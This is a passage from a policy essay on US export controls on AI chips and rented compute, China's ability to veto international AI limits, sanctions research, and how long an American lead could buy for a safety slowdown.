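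In June 2026 the United States applied its controls to finished AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. The suspension was brief, but businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The order did little to hold China back, since Anthropic did not offer its models there.

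### The rule of November 2026

The controls left a gap for rented chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that in May BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to receive advanced chips. But the subsidiaries could apparently still rent the chips. On 16 November BIS filed a new rule on remote access, which took effect three days later.

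BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to customers. A separate licence requirement covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are for American companies that meet reporting rules. BIS also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

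The threshold for a "large amount" is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips across them. An exporter must also find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

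A supply of chips just below the threshold is still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 760 such chips, the same training would take about five months. The rule therefore leaves room to train a good 2024 model abroad, but little room to train a leading 2026 model.

Data centres that already supply more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the rule's effects will not be visible before 2027. Its legal basis may also be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that computing services fell outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS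 now claims that much of this renting has been illegal since 2023, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks.

The November rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Control over finished models now depends mostly on individual orders like the one to Anthropic and on what developers choose to release. BIS has also twice suspended a rule that would extend its restrictions to companies owned by listed buyers. The first suspension was part of a truce in which China eased its own controls on minerals, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* notes the second.

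A Chinese company planning a data centre in 2023 could not have predicted which chips it would be able to buy in 2026. This uncertainty may slow investment, but it also gives the company a reason to prefer a worse domestic chip that no foreign government can stop it from buying.

### Suppliers with vetoes of their own

The United States can stop Nvidia's sales to China by itself, but it cannot by itself stop China from making chips. The Netherlands is essential to an embargo on the most advanced lithography machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML deliver an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. If it allowed deliveries, nothing the United States bought or built would make up for the machines China received.

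The Dutch veto has limits because the light source in ASML's machines comes from a subsidiary in California. The United States could threaten to withhold it, or to apply its rules on foreign goods made with American technology. Doing either would also hurt TSMC and Intel, which need the same machines, so the American government has usually preferred to negotiate.

Japan's position is similar. Nikon is the only company besides ASML that makes the more advanced of the older lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that coat silicon with light-sensitive chemicals and then develop the pattern. Japanese firms also supply most of those chemicals. Japan tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September, nearly a year after the United States. Chinese factories kept buying whatever remained legal. In the first half of 2024,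 China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales, and those machines will be useful for many years.

Taiwan matters because a Chinese company that could order chips from TSMC would not need Chinese factories. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has reportedly done this already, through companies that hid the real customer. A 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites government officials as saying that TSMC made more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei this way. The checks on chip factories in the January 2025 rule address this problem, and the November 2026 rule makes them stricter.

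These governments are American allies, and none has asked for a payment like the transfers in the bargaining examples. They bear costs, mainly lost sales, and the United States has rewarded them with exemptions. For instance, the December 2024 controls on foreign-made equipment exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own.

Restricting rented compute requires the cooperation of many more governments than restricting extreme ultraviolet machines, because only one country can supply the machines, while dozens have the land and electricity for a data centre. Denying compute to Chinese developers is therefore a weakest-link good among the possible hosts, because the developers can rent wherever the checks are loosest. This explains why BIS singled out five countries in November and threatened any others that tolerate evasion.

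### Why a modest alternative supply matters

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, of Yale, Stanford and Columbia, model how a dominant state turns trade into power. Its power over a target state is the difference between what the target gets by accepting its demands and what the target gets by refusing and losing access to its goods. Their 2026 paper, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argues that a small loss of market share can remove much of this power. When the dominant state supplies 95% of an input, the target has almost no alternative, but at 85% the target has a meaningful choice and the leverage "dissipates rapidly".

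The formal version, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), measures power from two quantities. One is the share of spending on an input that goes to the dominant state, here called s. The other is the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how readily buyers switch suppliers when relative prices change. In the simplest case of the demand function they use, losing the dominant state's supply multiplies the target's effective cost of the input by:

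(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

If e is 3, a value chosen for illustration, losing the dominant state's supply makes the input 1/√(1 − s) times as expensive, where s is the dominant state's share of supply. That is 10 times as expensive if the share is 99%, about 3.2 times if it is 90%, and about 2.2 times if it is 80%. An alternative supplier that grows from 1% of the market to 10% therefore removes far more of the dominant state's leverage than one that grows from 10% to 20%.

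Their clearest example is Russia, which began to build its own payment system after Western sanctions in 2014. It was small by world standards but helped blunt the much heavier sanctions of 2022. They also used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for reactions to economic pressure. Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by doing more research and development at home, while Western firms mostly reported complying. This shows that the controls changed what Chinese firms did, but not that the research succeeded.

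Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant state can gain by promising to use its power sparingly, since other states then have less reason to build alternatives. The case for selling H200s relies partly on the same reasoning. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said in the January 2026 announcement that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". But a government can't both deny a rival computing power and keep it dependent by selling it chips, because every H200 that preserves China's reliance on Nvidia also adds to the computing power China could use for a forbidden system.

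The formula needs two corrections for AI. First, it assumes that a cut-off buyer can get more from the alternative supplier at the old price, but Chinese factories can't expand quickly, so the controls should hurt more at first than the formula implies. Second, the controls should weaken the veto less than the formula implies, because a veto over limits on AI requires only one project big enough to build a forbidden system, not a large share of the world's chips. A country with a tenth of the world's computing power could put much of it into a single project if its government were willing to leave little for other uses.

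### What China can make, buy, rent and copy

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run advanced AI. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI put the American share at about 75% and China's at 15%, using a database of known clusters of AI chips. The database covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese companies publish less about their data centres, so the split is uncertain. It also counts chips by location, so China's share excludes any that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

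China is estimated to make few AI chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 output would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and forecast that this share would fall to about 2% in 2027. Both men were arguing for the controls, but the gap is so wide that a moderate error in their estimates would not close it.

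The gap in chip quality is smaller than the gap in quantity. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, performed about four-fifths as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia had launched three years earlier. Huawei also makes up for slower chips by connecting hundreds of them into one machine, which takes far more chips and electricity. Part of its output relied on stockpiled TSMC dies and imported memory, neither of which it can easily replace.

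Chinese factories have made progress without extreme ultraviolet machines. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, a generation of technology that TSMC had introduced about five years before. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

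Smuggling adds to this supply. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on scattered court cases and press reports. If the middle estimate is about right, the number smuggled in 2024 was not far below what Huawei could make in 2025, and the smuggled chips were probably better.

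Renting compute may have mattered even more. In a January 2025 discussion in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was among the largest customers of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. That was roughly the capacity of all of Meta's data centres in early 2024. Patel's figures are estimates, but they are consistent with National Law Review's observation that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips while demand in China fell.

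Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic competes with these developers and supports chip controls. Nobody outside the companies can say how much the answers improved the Chinese models. Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, requires chips, but far fewer than developing the same abilities from scratch.

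### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best models whose weights developers keep private. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks.

Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a test from the same month that gives an idea of what such a lag means. The institute and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3, a Moonshot model with published weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. On 41 tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, it never gained full control of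 the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off safeguards on the American models, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference.

Neither figure measures the lag between China and the United States, because American companies also publish weights and Chinese companies keep some models closed. Developers in both countries also have unreleased models that outsiders can't test. The cyber figure may not apply to research, engineering or other abilities a dangerous system would need.

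A developer's lag behind the leader doesn't show how fast it could advance on its own. A Chinese developer that trains partly on the answers of American models can stay a few months behind with much less computing power than its competitors use. If American developers stopped at some level, Chinese developers would have no better model to copy and would have to find the next improvements themselves. The measured lags therefore probably understate how long China would take to pass a limit that everyone else was keeping. But they may overstate it for a Chinese government project with far more chips than any company there has now.

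### How much time the controls buy

Supporters of the controls argue that the gap will widen. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading AI systems grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and a country that can't buy enough of the newest chips will struggle to keep up. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Opponents of the controls answer that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given system needs, and that the controls push China to build a chip industry it might otherwise have neglected.

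*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared published models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

Suppose a forbidden system needs as much computing power as the largest American project has today, and China's largest project has a tenth of that. If the requirement halves every eight months and China gets no more chips, its project will meet the requirement in about 27 months. If the project's computing power doubles every year instead of staying fixed, it will take about 16 months. Tighter controls that halved the project's starting computing power would add eight months in the first case and about five in the second.

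If the American project meanwhile triples its computing power every year, then after one year it has 15 times as much as the Chinese project, up from ten times, and China is about 19 months behind, up from 16. The gap has widened, as supporters of the controls predict. But China still reaches today's American level 16 months from now, as their opponents predict. For a limit on dangerous systems, the time China takes to reach a given level is the figure that matters, because the limit stays fixed while China approaches it.

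How long China would take depends on where the limit is set. If the forbidden systems need ten times as much computing power as today's largest American project, China will take about 32 months instead of 16. A halt elsewhere would also slow China down, since fewer researchers would be publishing improvements. If the computing power required then halved only every 16 months, China would reach today's American level in about 23 months. But China's actual disadvantage may be less than tenfold, since its models have stayed close to American ones.

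Chip and compute controls delay China's veto, probably by months and perhaps by two or three years, and could allow a short halt without China's consent. They also weaken the veto somewhat, because a country with few chips may be able to train a dangerous system but not run many copies of it. That helps against dangers that grow with the number of copies, such as mass cyber attacks, but hardly helps if a single system could cause a catastrophe.

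Chip and compute controls do not remove the veto. Premise 3 is false for a halt of about a year, but it is true for one that has to last a decade, unless the United States and its allies could keep lowering China's computing power as fast as algorithms improved. Selling H200 chips to China raises its computing power instead. The control on lithography machines would be the hardest to replace, but China may start making chips without ASML's best machines around 2030 if the people close to the Shenzhen project are right.

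## Whether pressure or payment can obtain consent

Since chip controls only delay China's veto, a limit on AI that must last many years will need China's consent. Premise 4 is that the United States cannot obtain this consent on terms it would accept. It could try pressure, by keeping its controls in place until China agrees, or payment, by offering China something it wants. It could withhold chips as pressure or offer them as payment, and having both uses for chips makes each harder.

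### Denying and coercing with the same controls

Denial works only while the controls stay in place. Coercion works only if the target believes that they will end when it complies and continue if it refuses. To a target deciding whether to comply, the prospect of ending the controls is worth:

(a − b) × L

L is the target's loss from the controls, a is the probability it assigns to the controls ending if it complies, and b is the probability it assigns to their ending if it refuses. In the earlier bargaining example, the essential state lost 30 by taking part. If L is 40, a is 90% and b is 10%, complying reduces its expected loss from the controls by 32 compared with refusing, so it agrees. If it puts a at only 50%, the reduction is 16 and it refuses. Under pure denial, a and b are both zero, so the target gains nothing by complying, however much damage the controls do.

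China has good reasons to think *a* is low. BIS justified the controls by China's military use of chips, and China would still have a military after signing an AI agreement. A later president or Congress could also bring the controls back. NDTV reports that William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more confrontational period once the new Congress meets in January 2027, because Democrats have signalled they will push for strict controls on the best chips. Meanwhile *b* is well above zero, since the United States approved sales of the H200 in return for a fee, without asking China to limit anything.

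A government can offer to lift some export controls and keep others, for instance by lifting those on chips but not those on lithography machines. But once it has made that offer, it can't rely on the chip controls to keep chips from China, and the lithography controls give China no reason to agree because they stay in place either way.

### How often sanctions work

Governments have long cut off trade, loans and aid to change what other governments do, so researchers can at least count the results. The best-known count is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economists Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott. The third edition (2007), which Oegg joined as an author, covers 174 cases. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demands, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. An earlier edition found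 40 successes among 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third.

In 1997 Robert Pape cut the 40 successes to five, a success rate of about 4%. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* summarises his reasons. He thought that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the cases. In eight others the target never made the concession, and six were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions. He considered the other three unclear.

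The disagreement is mostly about force. Counting the 18 excluded cases would raise Pape's total to 23, or 20%. Elliott defended counting sanctions that had worked alongside other kinds of pressure, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Her approach makes sense for judging whether sanctions are useful in general, but Pape's is the better guide here because the United States can't plan on using force to make a nuclear-armed rival sign a safety agreement. Even his rate may overstate the chance of success, since most of the targets were far weaker than the states that sanctioned them.

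The original data are also an unreliable basis for advice on how to design sanctions. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed them because statistical problems had significantly affected the book's recommendations.

Counts of sanctions tend to miss threats that worked, because a government that gets its way with a threat need not carry it out. Newer datasets therefore include threats. Bapat and colleagues used one of these datasets to test more than a dozen explanations for why sanctions and threats succeed, in thousands of combinations. The two that held up well were severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution.

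American chip controls may impose severe costs, but no international institution supports them. The United States also imposed them without first threatening to do so, when a threat might have worked. When it announced the controls in October 2022, it did not name any limit on AI that China could have accepted to avoid them. The fact that the controls have not produced such a limit so far is therefore weak evidence about whether coercion could.

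### Why rivals concede least

In the late 1990s the political scientist Daniel Drezner attributed the poor record of sanctions to targets' fear that conceding will hurt them in future conflicts. Suppose a target would lose 30 by meeting a demand and 40 by enduring sanctions. An ally would give in, but a rival expects more disputes with the same government and fears that a concession would leave it weaker and with a reputation for yielding. If it puts that future loss at 20, it would lose 50 in total by giving in, so it holds out.

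A government imposing sanctions will accept higher costs to weaken a rival than to discipline an ally, so it uses sanctions most readily against rivals, the states least likely to yield. Drezner called this the sanctions paradox.

The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* gives examples of allies that yielded to American pressure: Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956, several allies that were considering nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and Israel over new settlements in 1991. The article also reports the competing explanation that most American allies are democracies, and democratic elites care more about foreign opinion. The nuclear cases count against this, because South Korea and Taiwan were both dictatorships at the time. But both relied on American military protection, so they had more to lose than trade.

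The paradox fits the history of chip controls fairly well. The Netherlands and Japan, both allies, restricted their own exports after the United States asked them to, while Chinese firms responded to the controls by doing more research at home. But the size of the demand could explain this difference as well as the rivalry does, because the two allies gave up some sales, whereas China would have to give up a technology it considers central to its future.

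Drezner's reasoning is also weaker when a limit binds both sides. A state that gives in to a rival's demand usually strengthens that rival, but it may not if the rival accepts the same limit. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control treaties during the Cold War while expecting many more years of conflict. The terms still matter a great deal, because a freeze at today's levels would bind both countries equally on paper while leaving the United States ahead.

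### The minerals ban

China also has a chokepoint. In December 2024 it retaliated against new American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite (on which China had imposed stricter checks) and 36% of its mined antimony. The survey also ranked China first in germanium but gave no share.

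These shares imply very different leverage. In the formula of Clayton and colleagues, with the same illustrative elasticity of 3, losing a supplier with 99% of the market makes an input ten times as expensive, compared with only 1.25 times for a supplier with 36%. Shares of world production are a rough guide to what American buyers depend on, but gallium was clearly the stronger threat.

In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began controlling exports of seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside motors and missiles. It extended those controls in October. At the end of that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States granted tariff relief and suspended its rule on companies owned by listed buyers. China suspended the minerals ban for a year and paused its additional rare-earth controls.

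Neither side gave up its main position. The United States kept its controls on the best chips and on chipmaking equipment. China still required licences for the minerals, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains that China suspended only the second clause of its 2024 notice. The first clause, which bans exports to American military users, remained in force. China can thus switch the general ban on and off to coerce the United States in bargaining, while the military ban is a form of denial that stays in place whatever the United States does.

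The truce came under strain in November 2026, when the United States announced its rule on remote access to chips a few days before another summit, in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November, about a week after the rule, China extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. The wider truce expires on 10 January. On 25 November, according to VOA (2026), the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20% on China.

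China may have shown restraint because it feared worse. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told reporters that China needed to stop a spiral of new export controls and saw Trump as its best option. China may also have been saving its threat for later, since the first suspension lasted a year and this one only two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the new end date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal.

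In the earlier bargaining example, the dominant state gained nothing by threatening when retaliation did as much damage as the threat. The minerals ban and rare-earth controls seem to have roughly cancelled what the United States gained from its tariffs. They didn't make it give up its main chip controls, and the truce didn't limit AI. Each government was willing to trade steps it could reverse within months, but kept what it considered essential to its security. This matches Drezner's prediction that rivals concede little, and it is discouraging for a safety agreement that would have to last much longer than two months.

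### Cooperation and containment together

In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most prominent call for slower AI development, and he asked for both Chinese cooperation and continued chip controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

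He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and a slower pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He cautioned that coordination with authoritarian governments might be only partly possible and that compliance would be difficult to check.

In the essay, Amodei also asked the United States to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted the government to act against smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres as well. His reason was that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If American developers are nine months ahead, they can spend nine months on safety before a Chinese developer overtakes them. A wider lead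 allows a longer slowdown, so he wanted to keep it "as large as possible" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

The plan uses export controls for denial, which makes sense for the second step, where democracies slow down without China. The controls do nothing to obtain China's consent to the third step, because Amodei did not offer to lift them. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again combined coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". For the third step, he therefore has to rely mainly on China's own fear of dangerous AI. In an interview the day after the first essay, he called a Chinese refusal to slow down the hardest dilemma in his proposal, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026).

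Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. But Amodei does not speak for the US government, and President Trump rejected his call to slow down. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong about the danger.

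Chinese officials take some of the danger seriously. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the day after Amodei's. Chen warned that certain countries and organisations could now use AI to find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex attacks on Chinese infrastructure, citing American systems as examples. A government that mainly fears another country's AI may well want limits, but it will want that country limited first.

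If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while it restricts China's access to chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" asked Lizzi Lee, a researcher at the Asia Society Policy Institute, in the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*. She added that each country wants to prevent the other from holding a technological chokepoint over it.

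One possible answer is to cooperate only where neither side has to give up its controls. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which the newsletter Sinocism's author drafted with the help of an AI model, recommends quarterly talks on risks that threaten both countries, covering subjects such as AI accidents, biological weapons and the command of nuclear forces. This is a sensible plan for sharing warnings, and the two governments agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. But the proposal deliberately avoids the larger contest over technology, so it could not produce a limit on development that would require either side to give up much.

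### Whether controls bring China to the table

Defenders of chip controls say that without the controls, China has little reason to negotiate. They argue that China can wait if it expects to catch up soon, but that falling further behind would give it more to gain from a limit that also slows the United States. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the United States extend its lead over China both to gain time for managing risks and to increase its leverage in negotiations.

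These two aims conflict once talks begin. To gain time, the United States has to keep its lead, but it can use the lead as leverage only by offering to give some of it up. Fist and colleagues' argument therefore works best if the United States builds a lead first and trades part of it away later. China would have to believe that the United States will make that trade even while it watches the lead grow.

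*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) acknowledges that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal. This is more promising than relying on existing controls alone, because it combines a threat with terms that China might accept. A government can also call off a new threat more convincingly than it can dismantle controls that its own security officials consider necessary. The United States would still have to maintain the threat in the face of Chinese retaliation, and the minerals ban shows one form that retaliation might take.

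Critics think chip controls make agreement less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that American policy has blocked progress towards an international safety regime, which cannot work without China. It also blames the controls for China's retaliatory restrictions on mineral exports. The first claim is too strong, since the governments have kept talking about AI risks and would have found limits on development difficult even without the controls. The evidence for the second claim is good, at least for the December 2024 ban.

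A more serious worry is that the controls could work too well. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. Chinese leaders might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. This is Powell's commitment problem, in which a state that expects to be much weaker later may prefer to fight now. Controls that slowly widen the gap may encourage talks, but they could provoke the conflict that an agreement was meant to avoid if China came to expect that it would never catch up.

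The United States already has a lot of leverage over China through trade and finance, but it lacks a way to convince Chinese leaders that they would be better off after complying. Further controls raise L in the formula but do not raise a, and may lower it.

### Paying in chips

Instead of removing a penalty, the United States could offer China something in exchange for restraint. Chips are the obvious choice because China is short of them. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* describes the gap in computing power as almost certainly the largest single American advantage. It cites an executive at China's Tencent who called the shortage of chips and computing power the most severe problem. It adds that, without the export controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China.

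But chips add to the ability the agreement is supposed to restrain. In an earlier example, China's largest project had a tenth of the computing power that a forbidden system needed and would have passed the limit in about 16 months. Suppose the United States pays for an agreement with enough chips to raise that tenth to a half. If China then broke the agreement, it would pass the limit in only about five months. If inspectors took three months to discover the violation and governments took another three to respond, the response would come about a month too late. Without the chips, it would have come about ten months before China passed the limit.

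Providing chips also strengthens the recipient in later bargaining, because a state with more chips loses less if the agreement collapses and so can ask for more, as in Fearon's territorial model. The United States can't take back chips it has already delivered, though it can stop delivering replacements.

*Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that Amodei compared these exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. The comparison is exaggerated, because chips have many harmless uses and an H200 is not a weapon by itself. But it makes more sense as an objection to paying China in chips to accept AI limits than as an objection to most other trade, because chips, unlike food or medicine, would shorten the time China needed to break the agreement.

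Chips are a safer payment to states that couldn't build a forbidden system even with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested using chips as leverage in deals with countries aligned with neither the United States nor China. Such deals could win the cooperation that the United States needs for denial from governments that host data centres. Carnegie also warned that selling too freely outside China would let smuggling continue and move an important technology to countries that do not share American interests.

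### Payments that add less capability

Renting computing power to China would be safer than selling it chips. The owner of a data centre outside China could provide access month by month, watch for very large training runs and cut off access after a violation. This would solve much of the problem of paying in advance. But it would also give the United States a new chokepoint over China, and Lee says each country is trying to avoid that kind of dependence on the other. China might accept rented computing power for commercial services, but it would be unlikely to let its armed forces or its most important companies depend on it.

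Access to American models has a similar advantage, and copying them need not breach the agreement. Suppose the agreement forbids systems above a certain level of capability, and the United States offers China access to systems just below it. A Chinese developer that distilled them would be copying systems the agreement already permits, though the copies could still give it a better starting point for breaking the limit later. The United States would also have to overcome its suspicion of copying, since American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation in September 2026.

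Chinese leaders would have reason to doubt that access to American AI would last, since the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic cut off even customers in allied countries. China could protect itself by keeping enough of its own AI industry to replace the service, but that would also preserve some of its ability to defeat the limits.

Money and tariff relief would add less directly to China's AI capability than advanced chips would. They may also be worth less to China as payment, because a shortage of chips holds back its developers more than a shortage of money does. Tariff relief at least has recently gotten China to suspend something, but even modest cuts are slow to arrange. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen, a plan for each country to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods still had no announced starting date.

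A share of the benefits of advanced AI might appeal more to China. The United States could promise it a percentage of American AI revenue, or the right to use medicines and materials that AI systems help to discover. This would reduce what China loses by stopping, much as cheap substitutes reduced what countries lost by giving up CFCs. But most of the benefits would arrive years after China had begun to restrain its developers, which brings back the commitment problem.

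American restraint is the offer least likely to help China break a limit. If the United States accepted a limit of its own, China would face less danger from American AI, and the American lead would stop growing. The United States would have to give up part of that lead, and it is uncertain whether it would agree to do so. Premise 4 is probably true of any deal that relies on pressure alone or leaves China permanently behind. It has not been fairly tested for a deal that combines mutual limits with benefits either side can cut off, because the United States has never publicly offered China such a deal.

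## Whether the good can be supplied without the essential state

If China will not agree to limits on terms the United States could accept, the United States and its allies could try safety measures that don't need China's consent. Premise 5 is that no such measure would protect the world about as well as an agreement that includes China. The possible substitutes are a slower pace in the leading country, a coalition strong enough to set the terms, force against states that stay outside an agreement, and research and defences that work whether or not China cooperates.

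### Spending a lead

American developers are ahead, so they could slow down and use their lead for safety work without a treaty or inspectors in Chinese data centres. Amodei's September 2026 plan relies on this approach before any agreement with China.

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, measured by how long its developers normally take to make that much progress. It slows to a fraction r of its normal pace, while the rival advances at a fraction p of that same pace. The rival catches up after L/(p − r) months, and by then the slowdown has gained:

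extra time = L × (1 − r) / (p − r)

If the rival moves at the leader's old pace (p = 1), the extra time equals the lead, L, whatever r is. With a six-month lead, American developers could halt for six months or work at half speed for a year. Either way, safety researchers would get six extra months before China caught up.

The measured lag of four to seven months is therefore too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless the lead grows or China slows down too. The table assumes that American developers work at half speed and shows the fastest pace, relative to the normal American one, at which China could advance without catching up too soon.

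| American lead | To gain one extra year | To gain two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 67% | 58% |
| 7 months | 79% | 65% |
| 12 months | 100% | 75% |
| 24 months | 150% | 100% |

China might slow down without meaning to, because its developers learn from American models and papers. If half of their progress comes from following American work, then when American developers drop to half speed, China's pace would fall to 75% and the extra time would double to between eight and 14 months. That would cover one year at best. Nobody has measured the share of Chinese progress that comes from following American work, and it would probably fall as Chinese developers got used to finding their own improvements.

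A larger lead would help more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, estimates that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That matches the year or two Amodei has in mind, but only if American developers gave up the whole lead. The paper also calls for democracies to hold a commanding lead in 2028 for military and political reasons, which they couldn't do if they gave up those months. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of holding unquestioned beliefs and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The estimate may still be right, but it comes from an interested party.

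It is also hard to know when to slow down. Safety researchers probably learn most from models close to the dangerous level, so a developer has a reason to save its lead until then. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. A developer that waits to use its lead may therefore pass the dangerous level without noticing.

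The more basic problem arises when the lead runs out. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft agreement, expects the second-placed country to catch up and then carry on as before. By then American developers may know how to build a safer system, but the slowdown will not have made the Chinese system any safer unless its developers use what the Americans learned. A slowdown can protect the world from the leader's own mistakes, but it protects against the rival's only if the extra time produces a method the rival will adopt or a defence that works against the rival's system.

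### If the true lead is larger

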